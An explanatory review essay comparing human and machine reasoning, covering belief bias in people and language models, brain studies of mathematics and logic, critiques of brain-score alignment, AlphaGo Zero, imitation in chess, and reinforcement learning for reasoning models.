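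A more basic problem for judging reasoning is that the figure counts only the final choice, not the work behind it. A chess player choosing among 32 possible moves conveys 5 bits. If this takes five minutes, the rate is under 0.02 bits a second, regardless of how good the move is. Deep Blue also produced 5 bits for such a move, after examining about 200 million positions a second. The estimate helps predict how fast people can type or take in instructions, but it doesn't measure how well they reason.

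### Training, pen and paper

Practice can greatly increase how much people remember, but usually only of the material they practised. Around 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues trained a student to repeat strings of digits. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 digits, up from 7, mostly by treating groups of digits as running times. He could still repeat only about six letters.

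Patricia Cheng and colleagues found in 1986 that a university course in logic barely improved students' performance on the card task. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that even academic mathematicians get the abstract version right less than half the time. They still do much better than most people, but their training may not be the reason, since people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to become mathematicians.

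Pen and paper help with almost any subject because people can write things down instead of remembering them. To multiply 347 by 86 mentally, one has to remember that 347 × 6 is 2,082 while working out that 347 × 80 is 27,760, and then add the two. On paper, each step involves only a couple of digits and perhaps a carried digit, so the four-item limit hardly matters and a patient person can do calculations of almost any length.

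Working on paper does not make each step reliable, though. Someone who gets 99.9% of steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. Computers are better at such work partly because they are faster, but also because they make almost no mistakes.

### The same tests for machines

Language models can keep far more than four items available and write out long chains of reasoning. But they learn from text written by people, so they might learn people's mistakes too. Researchers have tested this mainly by looking for content effects, in which the subject matter of an argument affects how well someone judges its logic.

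The usual example is belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All oaks need light, and all trees need light, so all oaks are trees" is invalid, but it sounds convincing because its conclusion is true. Replacing "oaks" with "sunflowers" makes the flaw obvious. In an experiment from 1983, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

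Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of such arguments to people and to language models including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both did better when logic and belief supported the same answer, and both tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. On the card task, the models generally did better than the people, who were no better than chance overall. Both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

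The models may resemble people because they copied mistakes in human writing. Alternatively, people and models may both have learned to accept believable conclusions, a shortcut that usually works because most conclusions people meet in ordinary life are believable and true. If the second explanation is right, a machine could develop belief bias from accurate text.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents each argument as a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated the average difference between the lists for arguments the model labelled valid and those it labelled invalid, and did the same for statements it labelled true and false. The two differences were similar, and adding the truth difference to an argument's list could change whether the model labelled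 the argument valid.

They also measured how far belief affected the answers of Qwen3-14B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained in long reasoning. When it answered immediately, it recognised 97% of valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 61% of those with unbelievable ones. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, belief made a difference of 21 percentage points. When the model reasoned step by step, the difference fell to about 1 point. For Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without this training, the difference fell from 35 points to 10. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that asking a model to reason step by step often leaves the bias in place, because the model may produce logical-looking steps towards the believable answer.

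Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, found almost no belief bias in the best of the 14 models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 100% right when logic and belief agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a model trained to reason, appeared to have a bias of 28 points, but this is probably an artefact of the test. Logic and belief agreed on 82 arguments, of which 64 were invalid, and conflicted on 78, of which 58 were valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore appear to have a bias of 52 points. The Qwen model rejected more than half of the valid arguments, which alone would produce a gap of about 30 points.

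Differences between subjects have lasted longer on the card task. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 problems about duties and 80 about arbitrary rules, many of them with negatives. These are the results for the four models trained to reason, without any worked examples:

| Model | Rules about duties | Arbitrary rules |
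|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 40% |

All four models did far better on arbitrary rules than people do on the standard puzzle, which only 10% typically solve. The models did better still on rules about duties, which shows that a reasoner can have this pattern without having evolved to catch cheats, although the models may have learned it from people who did. People usually leave out a card they need, but the models often made different mistakes. On arbitrary rules, Qwen3-32B chose both right cards at least 90% of the time, and most of its errors came from adding a card it didn't need.

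Confirmation bias also appears in language models. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found it on the 2, 4, 6 puzzle. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine models general rules about made-up things, then added facts that supported or overturned a conclusion. Nearly all the models were better at accepting support than at revising an overturned conclusion, and several correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length nearly removed the bias.

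Learning from human text therefore seems to pass on some human weaknesses, but training in reasoning can remove much of the effect on problems with definite answers. The results are less encouraging for judgement. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions designed to reveal six human biases. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than those that didn't, and more reasoning did not reliably help. However, the models reasoned only briefly, with GPT-5.1 using fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average. The models in all these studies are also smaller or older than the best models of December 2026.

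Of the six biases Kraishan tested, the models clearly showed only anchoring in the same direction as people. In anchoring, an irrelevant number in the question pulls an estimate towards it. On four of the other biases, the models tended to lean the opposite way from people, though most of these reversals were uncertain because there were only five questions for each bias. Simply copying people would not produce reversals, so later training may have overcorrected some human habits. Even when a bias is reversed, an irrelevant detail still affects the model's decision.

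A machine can also avoid belief bias by using a program that checks the logic without regard to what the words mean. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a small language model translates an argument into symbols, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks whether the conclusion follows. The prover treats oaks and sunflowers alike, so any bias has to enter through the translation. This works well for arguments with two premises, but Kraishan's management decisions would be much harder to put into symbols.

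## Brain studies of reasoning, and how brain-like AI is

The evolutionary argument is strongest if the brain handles reasoning at least partly separately from sight and movement. Brain studies provide evidence on this, and on how different today's AI is from a brain.

### One learner or many mechanisms

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell says Yudkowsky took his low opinion of the brain's "spaghetti code" from Tooby and Cosmides's theory of evolved modularity, which Cannell contrasts with universal learning. If the mind is a patchwork of programs for particular problems, as evolved modularity holds, human generality must come from a recent addition that other primates lack. People would have only a crude early version of it, with a lot of room for improvement, and copying the brain would be a poor way to build AI.

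On the universal learning view, the cortex does something close to Bayesian inference, which means adjusting one's belief in each explanation according to how well it predicted the evidence. Intelligence then depends mainly on how much computation goes into training. Cannell thinks people are scaled-up primates that get about ten times as much training, with roughly a factor of three from a larger brain and another three from a longer childhood. If this view is right, any sufficiently flexible network will become intelligent with enough training, and Cannell considers OpenAI's GPT models a successful test of it. The models show that one learning method can produce many skills, but the brain might still work differently.

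In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of the cortex performs the same basic operation, because it has much the same layered structure everywhere. An area would then be visual or auditory only because of where its inputs come from. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT tested this on newborn ferrets, using surgery that made nerve fibres from the eyes grow into the brain's pathway for sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the ferrets treated the signals reaching it as light. Similarly, people who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille, and in 1997 researchers made them misread letters by aiming magnetic pulses at it.

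The cortex is not completely uniform, though. Motor areas lack a clear version of one of the usual six layers, and the rewired ferrets' map of angles was less orderly than a normal one. Areas that specialise in faces appear in nearly the same place in almost everyone, which suggests that genes guide the wiring. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, adds that the cortex is only one part of a design that vertebrates have kept for 500 million years. Other parts, such as the cerebellum and basal ganglia, have their own learning rules.

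So the cortex looks like a flexible learner with much inborn wiring, which fits neither view in its extreme form. Selection for better perception probably improved a learning method that people now also use for mathematics, and this weakens premise 1. But the rewiring experiments only exchange one sense for another. Sight, hearing and touch all involve finding patterns in a stream of signals, and a method that excels at this might still be poor at a thousand-step deduction.

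### Old areas, new uses

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so people can hardly have evolved a brain area for it. Yet in every script researchers have tested, readers recognise words with nearly the same patch of the left visual cortex. In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explained this as neuronal recycling, in which a cultural invention takes over brain areas that evolved for something similar and is constrained by their limits. Children often confuse b with d, perhaps because the visual system evolved to treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing. In a lecture, Dehaene (2017) proposed that higher mathematics likewise recycles areas for time, number and space.

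The main evidence comes from *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016). The study used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to scan 15 professional mathematicians and 15 specialists in the humanities and social sciences. Participants heard statements, thought about each for four seconds, and judged it true, false or meaningless. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." Other statements were about general knowledge, such as whether the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts.

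The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements right and 65% of the general-knowledge ones. The non-mathematicians did equally well on general knowledge (64%) but scored only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%. In the mathematicians, algebra, analysis, topology and geometry all activated the same areas in both halves of the brain, towards the front, the top and the lower sides, but not the language areas. In non-mathematicians, the areas that mathematicians used for higher mathematics respond to ordinary numbers and formulas.

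Some of these areas become active during almost any hard task, so the result might reflect effort rather than mathematics. Amalric and Dehaene checked this by comparing mathematical statements that participants found easy with general-knowledge statements they found hard. The easy mathematical statements still produced more activity in these areas.

The scans don't establish how arithmetic and higher mathematics are related. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist who was not part of the research team, said in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that learning arithmetic might lay the foundation for higher mathematics, or becoming a mathematician might change how one does arithmetic. Each point in an fMRI scan also covers a huge number of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same point while using different cells. Judging a statement in four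 seconds is also a very different task from finding a proof.

Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues scanned young children at the end of preschool and in each of the next two years to look for the same network (*Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, 2026). Even when the children were five or six, sentences about arithmetic and geometry activated the areas that respond to mathematics in adults more than sentences about social life did. As the children grew older, the response grew mostly by strengthening in tissue that was already active, and less by spreading into new tissue. This supports recycling over theories in which the network separates from the rest only after long exposure to language. However, most five-year-olds have already heard years of talk about numbers, so the study can't show how much of the network is inborn.

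If Dehaene is right, people do mathematics with old brain systems that evolution refined for rough judgements of number and position, which monkeys, fish and even bees can make. Mathematicians have to use these systems for exact work on infinite sets and spaces with many dimensions, so the systems could be as far from ideal as Moravec supposed, though for a different reason.

### Logic without language

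*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that thinking in general does not depend on the brain's language areas. It cites a double dissociation, meaning that language and thought can each survive the loss of the other. Some people whose strokes have destroyed almost all their language can still do algebra, while some people with severe intellectual disabilities speak fluently.

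In *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning*, Kean et al. (2026) tested logic directly by scanning healthy adults as they worked out rules from examples (induction) and judged whether conclusions followed from their premises (deduction). There were 29 participants in the scans, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. Neither task relied on the language areas. Two people with massive damage to those areas also tried the induction task. One, aged 50, did better than a comparison group of 40 people of similar age, and the other, aged 78, did about as well as that group.

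Other patients did much worse. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports on a test in which patients had to discover rules for sorting cards. About 70% of them found at least two of the six categories, but no patient with a severe loss of comprehension did. Many of those who had mainly lost grammar did well. A stroke that destroys comprehension may also damage neighbouring areas that reasoning needs, so one patient who reasons normally without language is stronger evidence about whether reasoning depends on language than many who fail.

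A harder objection is that someone who loses language at 50 has already used it for decades to acquire concepts. Dehaene's lecture cites the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who thinks language lets people combine the older systems for number and space. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts, chiefly for communicating with oneself. Scans of adults can't rule out either idea.

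The studies suggest that abstract reasoning is more than one ability. Induction activated the multiple demand network, the areas that respond to most kinds of difficult task. Deduction apparently did not, which MIT's McGovern Institute describes as surprising, and it activated other areas instead. Within arithmetic, exact calculation and approximation also produce different patterns of activity, according to *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*. *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, which pooled earlier scans, found that deduction activated a wide network, including a frontal region also used for language. That overlap may only reflect reading the problems. In *Seeing inferences*, people drew conclusions from watching wordless scenes, and the network looked much like the one for verbal deduction.

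Kean (2026) lists another preprint whose title makes a stronger claim, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*. If formal reasoning has its own network, a machine might surpass people at it without matching them at anything else. The machine would not necessarily be better at induction too, which seems closer to what scientists do when they look for a theory.

### The embodiment objection

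The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence depends on skills people acquire by having bodies and living among others. An experienced driver knows when to brake without consulting rules, and could not write down everything behind the decision. Dreyfus expected programs built on explicit rules to fail outside simple, artificial settings.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepted much the same evolutionary timetable as Moravec but drew a different lesson from it. Around 1990 he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, and very little time to get from there to human experts. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple for a creature that can already perceive and act, and that researchers should build such creatures first.

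The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez applied the objection to mathematics in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They argued that people understand addition as putting collections of objects together, a set as a container, and infinity as an endless process that still reaches a final result. On their account, nobody would have had these ideas without a body.

Neuronal recycling gives the objection some support, because the brain areas that mathematicians use also deal with space. But no single sense seems essential. Researchers found activity in the usual mathematical network when they scanned three mathematicians who had been blind since birth or childhood. Ganguli also points out that although seeing and handling things might help explain why children need so few words to learn a language, it's less clear how watching more scenes and objects would equip anyone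 to discover general relativity.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without everything else that animal brains have learned to do. Moravec had praised STRIPS, a 1970s program that could work out how to stack blocks. Narayanan replies that such programs succeed only where someone has specified every rule, and that reasoning anywhere else takes common sense, which is supposedly one of the things that are hard for machines.

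Computers without bodies have since proved famous theorems, so a reasoner does not need a body of its own, at least for tasks whose results can be checked. This refutes the strongest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that mathematical ideas could arise without bodies, because language models learn from text written by people who have them. If Lakoff and Núñez are right, that text is full of bodily metaphors for a model to pick up. A theorem prover such as Prover9 doesn't learn from text, but people choose its axioms and decide what is worth proving. A better test would be whether a machine that had never seen human writing could invent concepts that mathematicians found useful.

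### How today's systems differ from brains

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry out the method. Chips differ physically from nerve cells. The methods AI and the brain use are harder to compare, but at least three differences are clear.

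**Learning from errors.** Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Suppose an input x passes through two connections of strengths a and b, so the output is b × a × x. If x = 1, a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6. If it should have been 5, the error is 1, and the corrections are:

- to b, in proportion to error × a × x = 2
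- to a, in proportion to error × b × x = 3

The correction to connection a depends on the strength of b, a connection further along. Signals mostly cross synapses in one direction, and nobody has found how a synapse in the brain could get that information. The brain may use an approximation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can still learn when fixed random numbers replace b in this calculation.

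**Attention over stored text.** Most language models use a design called the transformer. The model compares each token with the earlier tokens in its context, gives each earlier token a weight, and combines their contents according to those weights. This lets it use the exact wording of hundreds of pages, whereas people can keep only about four items in mind.

Developers normally stop changing a model's connection strengths when training ends. The model can use information given to it in a conversation, but that information won't carry over to later conversations unless the developers store it or train the model again. In the brain, the same synapses that process information keep changing as a person learns.

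Ganguli adds that a transformer is one uniform structure trained as a whole, while the brain has distinct regions that exchange limited amounts of information. Machines also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and a network can completely misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to notice.

The similarities between brains and neural networks are more general. Both store knowledge in the strengths of connections between many simple units, and *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* traces language models to theories first developed to explain the brain. Ganguli notes that even attention is closely related to a modified version of John Hopfield's 1982 model of how networks of neurons recall a memory from part of it.

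### Brain scores

Researchers have tried to measure the resemblance. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with recordings of people reading or listening, in these steps:

1. Give the people and the model the same text, and record the activity of both.
2. Using part of the data, find the weighted sum of the model's units that best predicts the activity at each point in the brain.
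3. Use those weights to predict the brain's response to the rest of the text.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.
5. Divide it by a ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach with such noisy recordings.

The result is the model's brain score. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored close to 100% on two of the three sets of recordings and 32% on the third. Models that predicted the next word better tended to score higher. Even untrained networks did better than chance. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that AI was "rapidly converging on architectures that might capture key aspects of language processing" in people.

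For people reading short passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32. Squaring this gives about 0.10, so a score of 100% accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms* (2021) found a correlation of up to 0.23 between language model activations and brain activity in people listening to stories, about 60% of the maximum possible. Adding information about words further ahead raised the correlations by 23%. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reported signs of upcoming words in people's brain activity hundreds of milliseconds before they heard them.

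Critics have questioned whether these results show a shared method. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests that learning to predict words gives a model features useful for many purposes, so the model may match brain activity even if the brain does little predicting. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026) points out that neighbouring words are related, so brain activity caused by one word can look like a prediction of the next.

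The most detailed criticism concerns the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used. Brain activity changes slowly, so responses to sentences close together are similar whatever the sentences say. Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the data at random, which often put one sentence of a passage in the test data and its neighbours in the training data. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a dummy model that contained no information about language and only treated nearby sentences as similar. When the data were divided at random, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better.

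Hadidi and colleagues then kept whole passages or stories together, which reduced the dummy's score to zero. GPT-2 XL still predicted some activity, but simple features, mainly the position of a word or sentence and the rate at which words arrived, accounted for most of what it predicted. For the passages, they also included word meanings that don't change with context.

| Recordings | People | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit that the dummy explained (random division) | Share that simple features explained (passages kept together) |
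|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | 10 | over 80% | over 85% |
| Electrodes on the brain, reading sentences | 5 | over 50% | over 80% |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Position and word rate also explained over 98% of the untrained network's fit. An earlier version of this work, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), shows how a network can pick up such features without training. For example, adding up its activity over a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence. Among models that take context into account, those better at predicting words no longer had reliably higher brain scores.

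Hadidi and colleagues don't apply this conclusion to the whole field. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one of them divided the data at random. Studies with more people and longer stories often do find that models that predict words better also fit brain data better.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a stricter standard. A model had to predict brain activity better than scrambled controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, get worse in specific ways when the relevant information was missing, and come close to the level at which brain recordings agree with each other. None of 146 comparisons passed. One control, the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer matched the words, often did best. But the standard may be too strict, because in one of the three main sets of recordings, even comparisons between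 two people's brains failed the part of the test that Jia applied to them.

All these scores concern understanding language. If Fedorenko and colleagues are right that people reason outside the brain's language areas, even a perfect match with those areas would not show whether a model reasons as people do.

In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that models trained to reason write more on problems that take people longer. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues later changed how much one of OpenAI's models wrote and found little effect on its accuracy in five of six tasks (*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, 2026). The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which takes people longer. The researchers suggest that models have simply learned to write more about problems that look hard.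 However, written reasoning does matter on some tasks, since it nearly removed Qwen3-14B's belief bias.

### If machines converge on the brain's methods

Suppose engineers who only want a machine to predict text or solve problems keep arriving at the brain's methods. A language model that surpassed people would then show that those methods work even better with more speed, memory and practice. It would be much weaker evidence that a different approach is superior, and it would suggest that evolution had found a good method for reasoning.

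Some of the resemblance between AI and the brain may instead come from training on human writing. Cannell argues that this training partly copies human minds, much as engineers train one network to imitate another from examples of its outputs. Such resemblance would not show that the brain's methods are best.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) arranges known minds, natural and artificial, by features such as how they process information, and finds large regions that no known mind occupies. It attributes these gaps partly to accidents of evolution and partly to physical constraints and the limits of engineering. Machines could occupy regions that evolution happened not to reach, but physical constraints would push them towards the same solutions as brains.

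Deep Blue and theorem provers use hand-written methods that are plainly unlike the brain's, so there is no question of whether they converged on the brain's methods. Nobody can yet describe a language model's methods, or a mathematician's, in that much detail. A language model can prove a theorem without the brain's parts or its way of learning, but it may still find the proof in much the way a person would.

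## Machine-learning experiments with and without human examples

Researchers can test how much a machine's skill depends on imitating people by training one version on human examples and another without any, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and comparing the two. DeepMind made the best-known such comparison in 2017, using programs that play Go.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned first by predicting human experts' moves and then by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned by self-play alone.

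AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at the good ones, and an estimate of who will win. At the start, both are random. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the program has not yet examined.
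2. The network estimates who is winning in the new position, and the program updates the average value of every move along that line.
3. The program plays a move, favouring the ones it explored most.
4. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates move closer to the actual results.
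6. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over.

Within a simulation, the program always follows the move with the highest total of Q, its average value so far, and a bonus U:

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability the network first gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position, n is the number that have tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and the network gives move A 80% and move B 20%. After 100 simulations, the program has tried A 80 times, with an average value of 0.50, and B 20 times, with an average of 0.55. A's total is 0.50 + 0.8 × 10/81, or about 0.60, and B's is 0.55 + 0.2 × 10/21, or about 0.65, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, the program will eventually try it more often than A, and training will teach the network to prefer it.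 Because the network learns from the search's corrections, the program can improve without human examples.

After three days of training on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, which had learned partly from human games, 100–0. But AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Two improvements to the design, neither involving human data, each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

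For a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in records of human games, and it learned to predict about 60% of them. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

The blog post *A ceiling for human expertise* estimates from a published chart that AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched professionals' moves only about half the time, and suggests that this has implications for human expertise in general. But not all of the disagreements are human errors, since a position may have several equally good moves. Even the network trained to predict people's moves missed about 40% of them, though in a different set of games.

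AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and had some hand-made features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Human knowledge was therefore unnecessary and perhaps a slight handicap. But since AlphaGo Master had also become far better than any person, most of the superhuman strength came from self-play and search, not from the lack of human examples.

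Search also matters a great deal during play. The larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone, playing its top choice of move without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. That is slightly below the rating of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn in Go, but the program learned them only late in training. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often.

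People had built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years and millions of games, yet their play was still well below the best possible. This supports premise 3 more strongly than beating an individual would. But Go is an unusually favourable subject. Its rules are complete, so the program could work out exactly what position any move would produce. And although Go programs were superhuman on average, they were not reliable, since people later found ways to exploit their weaknesses.

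### How an imitator can beat its teachers

A system trained only to imitate can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from. Suppose three players each have a 70% chance of finding the right move, independently of the others. All three find it 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two find it 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the right move wins a majority vote 78.4% of the time. A model trained on many people's games learns how often they choose each move, so always playing the most common move amounts to taking a vote among them.

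Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They used data from about a billion games on the website Lichess to train small transformers to predict the next move from a written list of the moves so far, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. When the models nearly always chose the move they predicted as most likely, the first two reached ratings of about 1500, well above the players they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players in its training data.

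The gain depends on choosing the most likely move. A model that picks each move as often as people do performs like the average of the players it learned from, and the researchers proved that it cannot beat the best of them. Switching to the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that voting mostly prevents occasional blunders. The researchers think the third model failed to improve because stronger players' moves are more alike, which leaves fewer individual mistakes for a vote to cancel. Their data did show less variety in the moves of higher-rated players.

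Voting can also combine specialists. If one player is good at openings and another at endgames, and their mistakes elsewhere are random, the good moves will stand out in both parts of the game.

But voting lowers accuracy when most people make the same mistake. Only about 10% of people solve Wason's abstract card task, so the chance that at least two out of three independent people solve it is just 2.8%. A model that gave the most common human answer would get it wrong. Imitation can thus remove individual slips, but it preserves the errors that people share, which are the errors we would expect if evolution had left human reasoning badly organised. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say they found no evidence of new abstract reasoning, only the removal of errors.

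### Rewarding language models for correct answers

With reinforcement learning, a language model can improve on what people wrote. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A program checked the answers, and DeepSeek also rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of first training the model on worked solutions.

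The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

adjustment = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to write answers like the two correct ones.

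On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, R1-Zero's single-attempt score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the model's most common answer across 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its work, though nobody had given it examples of this. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek used some worked examples to train the final version, R1.

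R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but unlike that system, it started from a language model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. This prior training matters because if all eight answers to a problem are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that such methods cannot make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer.

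### Does the training add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning only brings out what a text-trained model can already do. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. On this measure, a model that succeeds in only 1% of its attempts at a problem has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 tries. Here are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, on test problems from mathematics competitions:

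| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. With many attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Some of the original model's successes might have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Most of those problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions did better than the original however many attempts both had.

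Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in a project called ProRL. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most on the tasks where the original had been weakest.

Part of the disagreement comes from how performance is measured. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model gets one answer in eight right, it is practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it does make the model's answers more alike, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. When they tracked individual problems, they found that some unsolvable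 problems had become solvable but a larger number of solvable ones had become unsolvable, so the overall score hid the gains. When they trained the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed, its 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

Whether a model gains anything new also depends on what it has already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled this by training small models entirely on program-generated arithmetic problems. The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made them more reliable but did not increase the number they could solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, increased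 the number they could solve at that length and at longer ones.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models that could reliably carry out every step of a task still failed to improve if they never happened to combine the steps during training. With a modest number of examples of combined steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. Similarly, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models about 20 worked solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds, all for problems at or just beyond the limit of the models' ability. With reinforcement learning after each round, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

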